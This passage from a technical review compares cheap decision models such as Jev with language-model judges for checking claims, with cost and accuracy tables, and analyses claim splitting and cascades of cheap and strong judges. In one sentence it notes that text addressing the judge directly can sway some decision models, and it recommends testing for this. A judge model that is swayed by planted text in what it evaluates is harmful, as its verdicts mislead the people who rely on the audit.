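An answer with 25 claims therefore takes up to 775 passes, and the classifier reads the entire source five times for each claim. Each pass takes little compute, but Oukelmoun and colleagues did not time the system and leave open whether it is faster than one long query to a language model. On news summaries, it had an F1 of 0.73 when Llama 3.1 8B did the splitting and 0.77 when Gemma 2 9B did. Compressed versions of the same two models scored 0.32 and 0.59 when they judged the summaries themselves. The system caught nearly all the faulty summaries, but about 36% to 42% of its flags were false alarms, and on summaries of dialogue nearly 80% were. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with *MiniCheck*, its closest rival.

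#### Splitting without the source

Splitting a text is expensive mainly when a large model then rereads the source for every piece. Song and colleagues avoid this by dividing the work. A large model rewrites a reviewer's comment as up to six explicit statements without seeing the paper. A cheap decision model, Jev, then checks each statement against the paper, and the lowest score becomes the score of the comment. The cost of one comment is

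cost = one large-model query on the comment + (number of statements) × (one short decision about the statement + one reading of the paper at the cheap price).

The short decision settles whether the paper could answer the question at all, since some statements concern general knowledge.

| System, with comments checked separately | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural sciences | Cost |
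|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper | 63% | 67% | 68% | 100% |
| Jev checks the whole comment | 50% | 61% | 59% | 2% |
| PremiseCheck | 63% | 69% | 68% | 47–51% |
| PremiseCheck, no reasoning | 63% | 64% | 66% | 20–25% |

On reviews of language-processing papers, splitting each comment into parts raised Jev's accuracy from chance to the level of GPT-5.5. Using GPT-5.5 instead of Jev to check the parts was no more accurate, and it cost 3.1 times as much as having GPT-5.5 judge the whole comment. In this experiment, splitting was worth its cost because a cheap model could do the checking.

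All the scores are low, however, and splitting caused errors of its own. In a sample of false alarms on the language-processing reviews, 58% arose because the rewritten statements added to or distorted what the reviewer had said. PremiseCheck also lost its price advantage when all the comments in a review were checked together. GPT-5.5 alone, without reasoning, then scored 68% at 8% of the original cost, while PremiseCheck scored 69% at 20%. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance.

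PremiseCheck did gain from asking more questions, as long as the questions were different. Jev received 16 versions of each question in a single query, half asking whether the paper supported the statement and half asking whether it contradicted it. The score on language-processing reviews rose from 63.1% to 65.7%, and the gain came from the questions about contradiction. Those questions added information because a paper can fail to support a statement without contradicting it, for example by never mentioning it.

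### Decision models

Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens read and nothing for output. Checking 25,000 claims separately against 8,000-token sources therefore costs $8.40, about as much as having the $1 model read each source once. A single request can also contain many questions. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, asking for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the typical response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds.

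TypeSafe has not disclosed how Jev works or what data it was trained on. In the early studies, the answer format did not seem to make decision models more accurate. When researchers read the probabilities of the permitted answers from a comparable ordinary language model, that model did about as well. Tang and Zheng conclude that training and the quality of the underlying model probably matter more, and that Jev's clearest advantages are its speed and low cost.

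#### What they judge well

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. A thousand judgments cost $0.04 with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6, and the median response time was 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. When judging short answers to factual questions with the evidence supplied, Jev was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 88.4%. Both models caught 80% of the false answers, but Jev wrongly rejected 5.6% of the correct ones, compared with 2.9% for GPT-6.

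Jev kept pace when the judge could read the verdict directly from the text, but trailed by 13 points on computer code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge had to work the verdict out. Neither spending more nor reasoning helped much when there was no source. On 200 general replies without a source, Jev agreed with human labels about 54% of the time and GPT-5.4 56%, although their average confidence was above 90%.

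Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* and found that they differ a great deal. The table shows four of them and the four language-model judges. On JudgeBench, models pick the correct answer from two, and on RewardBench 2 they pick the best of four. GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each question.

| Judge | JudgeBench | With reference | RewardBench 2 | With reference | Calibration error |
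|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 79.1% | 0.030 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% | 0.019 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6% | 91.1% | 75.7% | 81.1% | 0.039 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 68.5% | 0.058 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | – | 76.2% | – | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | 82.7% | – | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | – | 87.8% | – | 0.038 |
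| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | – | 88.5% | – | 0.087 |

Without a reference answer, the best decision models roughly matched GPT-5.6 when it did not reason, but on JudgeBench they were 8 to 10 points behind the judges that did. A reference answer closed nearly all of that gap. GPT-5.6 still did the reasoning when it wrote the reference, and the decision model only had to compare two answers. If the reference is wrong, every verdict based on it is likely to be wrong too.

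The saving comes from sharing one reference among many answers. In a test with 16 candidate answers per question, one GPT-5.6 reference and 16 Jev queries cost half a cent, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost 8.3 cents. The two methods picked a correct answer about equally often (90.8% and 91.2%). On RewardBench 2, the reference helped weaker models but lowered the accuracy of the strongest ones, probably because a good answer there need not resemble the reference. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with news summaries.

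Jev had the lowest calibration error of any judge in the test, but Subramanian calculated it by pooling several sets of paired answers, which can hide larger errors on individual sets. The strongest decision models also trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs, a serious weakness for an auditor that has to read long sources. Text that addresses the judge directly can sway some decision models far more than others, so it is worth testing a model for this before relying on it.

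An experiment with two small models suggests that the reasoning judges score higher because they reason before answering. Kev-4B is a decision model built on the same base as Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model of the same size. When Qwen answered without reasoning, the two performed about equally on four of five tests. When it reasoned, Qwen reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, while Kev's best score without a reference was 68.3%. Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop when reasoning, and Kev took 0.7.

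#### Cheaper, with the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, compares the decision models Jev and Perplexity's Decider with low-priced language models from three other companies. The models scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, for 5,003 judgments in all. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. But each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons. These conclusions held whether the language models saw all the criteria at once or one at a time.

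The two kinds of judge also often made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 48%. Some of this overlap may come from the labels. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On one of those sets, giving every reply the same mark would have matched the raters more often than Jev or any of the three language models did.

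### Cascades

A *cascade* sends every claim to a cheap judge, keeps its verdict if its confidence is above a threshold, and passes the rest to a stronger judge. If the passed-on claims are about as expensive as the others, the cost per claim is

cost = cheap judge's price + share passed on × stronger judge's price.

Suppose Jev checks the 25,000 claims separately for $8.40 and passes 30% of them to the $1 model, which rereads the source for each one. The second stage costs $60, bringing the total to about $68. Having the $1 model check every claim separately would cost $200.

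The threshold determines how much accuracy the user gives up. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) use labelled cases to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. Li and colleagues use a simpler rule. They run both judges on about 100 labelled items, calculate the cascade's score at each threshold, and choose the most permissive threshold that scores no more than two percentage points below the stronger judge alone.

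A sample this small can mislead. In one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed, but the true loss could plausibly have been as high as 4.3 points. A stricter version of the rule requires even that upper estimate to stay within two points, which raised the threshold to 0.95. In simulations, the stricter rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

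The table shows how Jev and GPT-6 performed together on pairs not used to set the threshold. Jev judged each pair in both orders. The last row uses thresholds set by the stricter rule.

| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Passed to GPT-6 | Cost, compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
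| Two new tests of correctness | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade roughly matched GPT-6 each time, but the saving shrank from 73% to 24% as the questions got harder for Jev. A threshold that works on easy questions can also fail on hard ones. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the simple rule gave a threshold of 0.7, which worked on RewardBench but lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

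Jev's confidence is least useful when something misleads it. When the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, Jev made more confident mistakes, and a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have scored one point below GPT-6.

#### Why accuracy hardly rises

In a cascade, a cheap judge decides some claims and passes the rest to a stronger judge. On the claims the cheap judge decides, the cascade can beat the stronger judge only where the cheap judge is right and the stronger one would be wrong. Suppose the cheap judge decides 700 of 1,000 claims, and the stronger judge would have been wrong about 30 of those. If the cheap judge is also wrong about 27 of the 30, the cascade can avoid at most three of the stronger judge's errors, a gain of 0.3 percentage points across all 1,000 claims. On the claims passed on, the stronger judge can correct only those of the cheap judge's mistakes that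 it doesn't make itself.

This is why the cascades in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* saved money but gained little accuracy. They beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. When the second stage used the same companies' more expensive models, the largest gain was only 1.7 points.

GPT-6 was a more useful second stage for Li and colleagues because its mistakes on hard questions differed from Jev's. On JudgeBench it was right about 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. But where Jev was completely confident, the two models were right or wrong together on all but two of 2,332 items, including about 50 apparent errors that no confidence threshold could correct. Some of these may be labeling errors. When a person reviewed 26 factual answers that both models seemed to have misjudged, the evidence contradicted or failed to support the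 label in 24 cases.

Other cascades show the same pattern of savings without much gain in accuracy. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), Jev passed its uncertain cases to Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google. The pair matched Gemma's accuracy on two tests at 52% and 64% of Gemma's cost. On the second test, Jev passed only 26% of cases to Gemma, so most of the pair's cost was Jev's own. A cascade saves much only if its first stage is much cheaper than its second. The first stage need not be a decision model. Tang and Zheng describe one study in which a cascade starting with a cheap language model cost less on an outside test than one starting with Jev, and was no less accurate.

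Auditors have a further difficulty because the claims in an answer usually share a source. If the cheap judge forwards 30% of claims at random, almost every answer with 25 claims will contain at least one of them, so the stronger judge has to read almost every source. Even if the cheap judge forwards only 2%, the stronger judge has to read about 40% of the sources. Once it has read a source, checking the answer's other claims adds little cost. In the earlier example, the $1 model could read all 1,000 sources and check every claim in batches for $8, compared with $68 for the cascade. A cascade over separate claims can still save money if the stronger judge writes long reasoning about each one, but for an auditor with one source per answer, batching is the cheaper option to try first.
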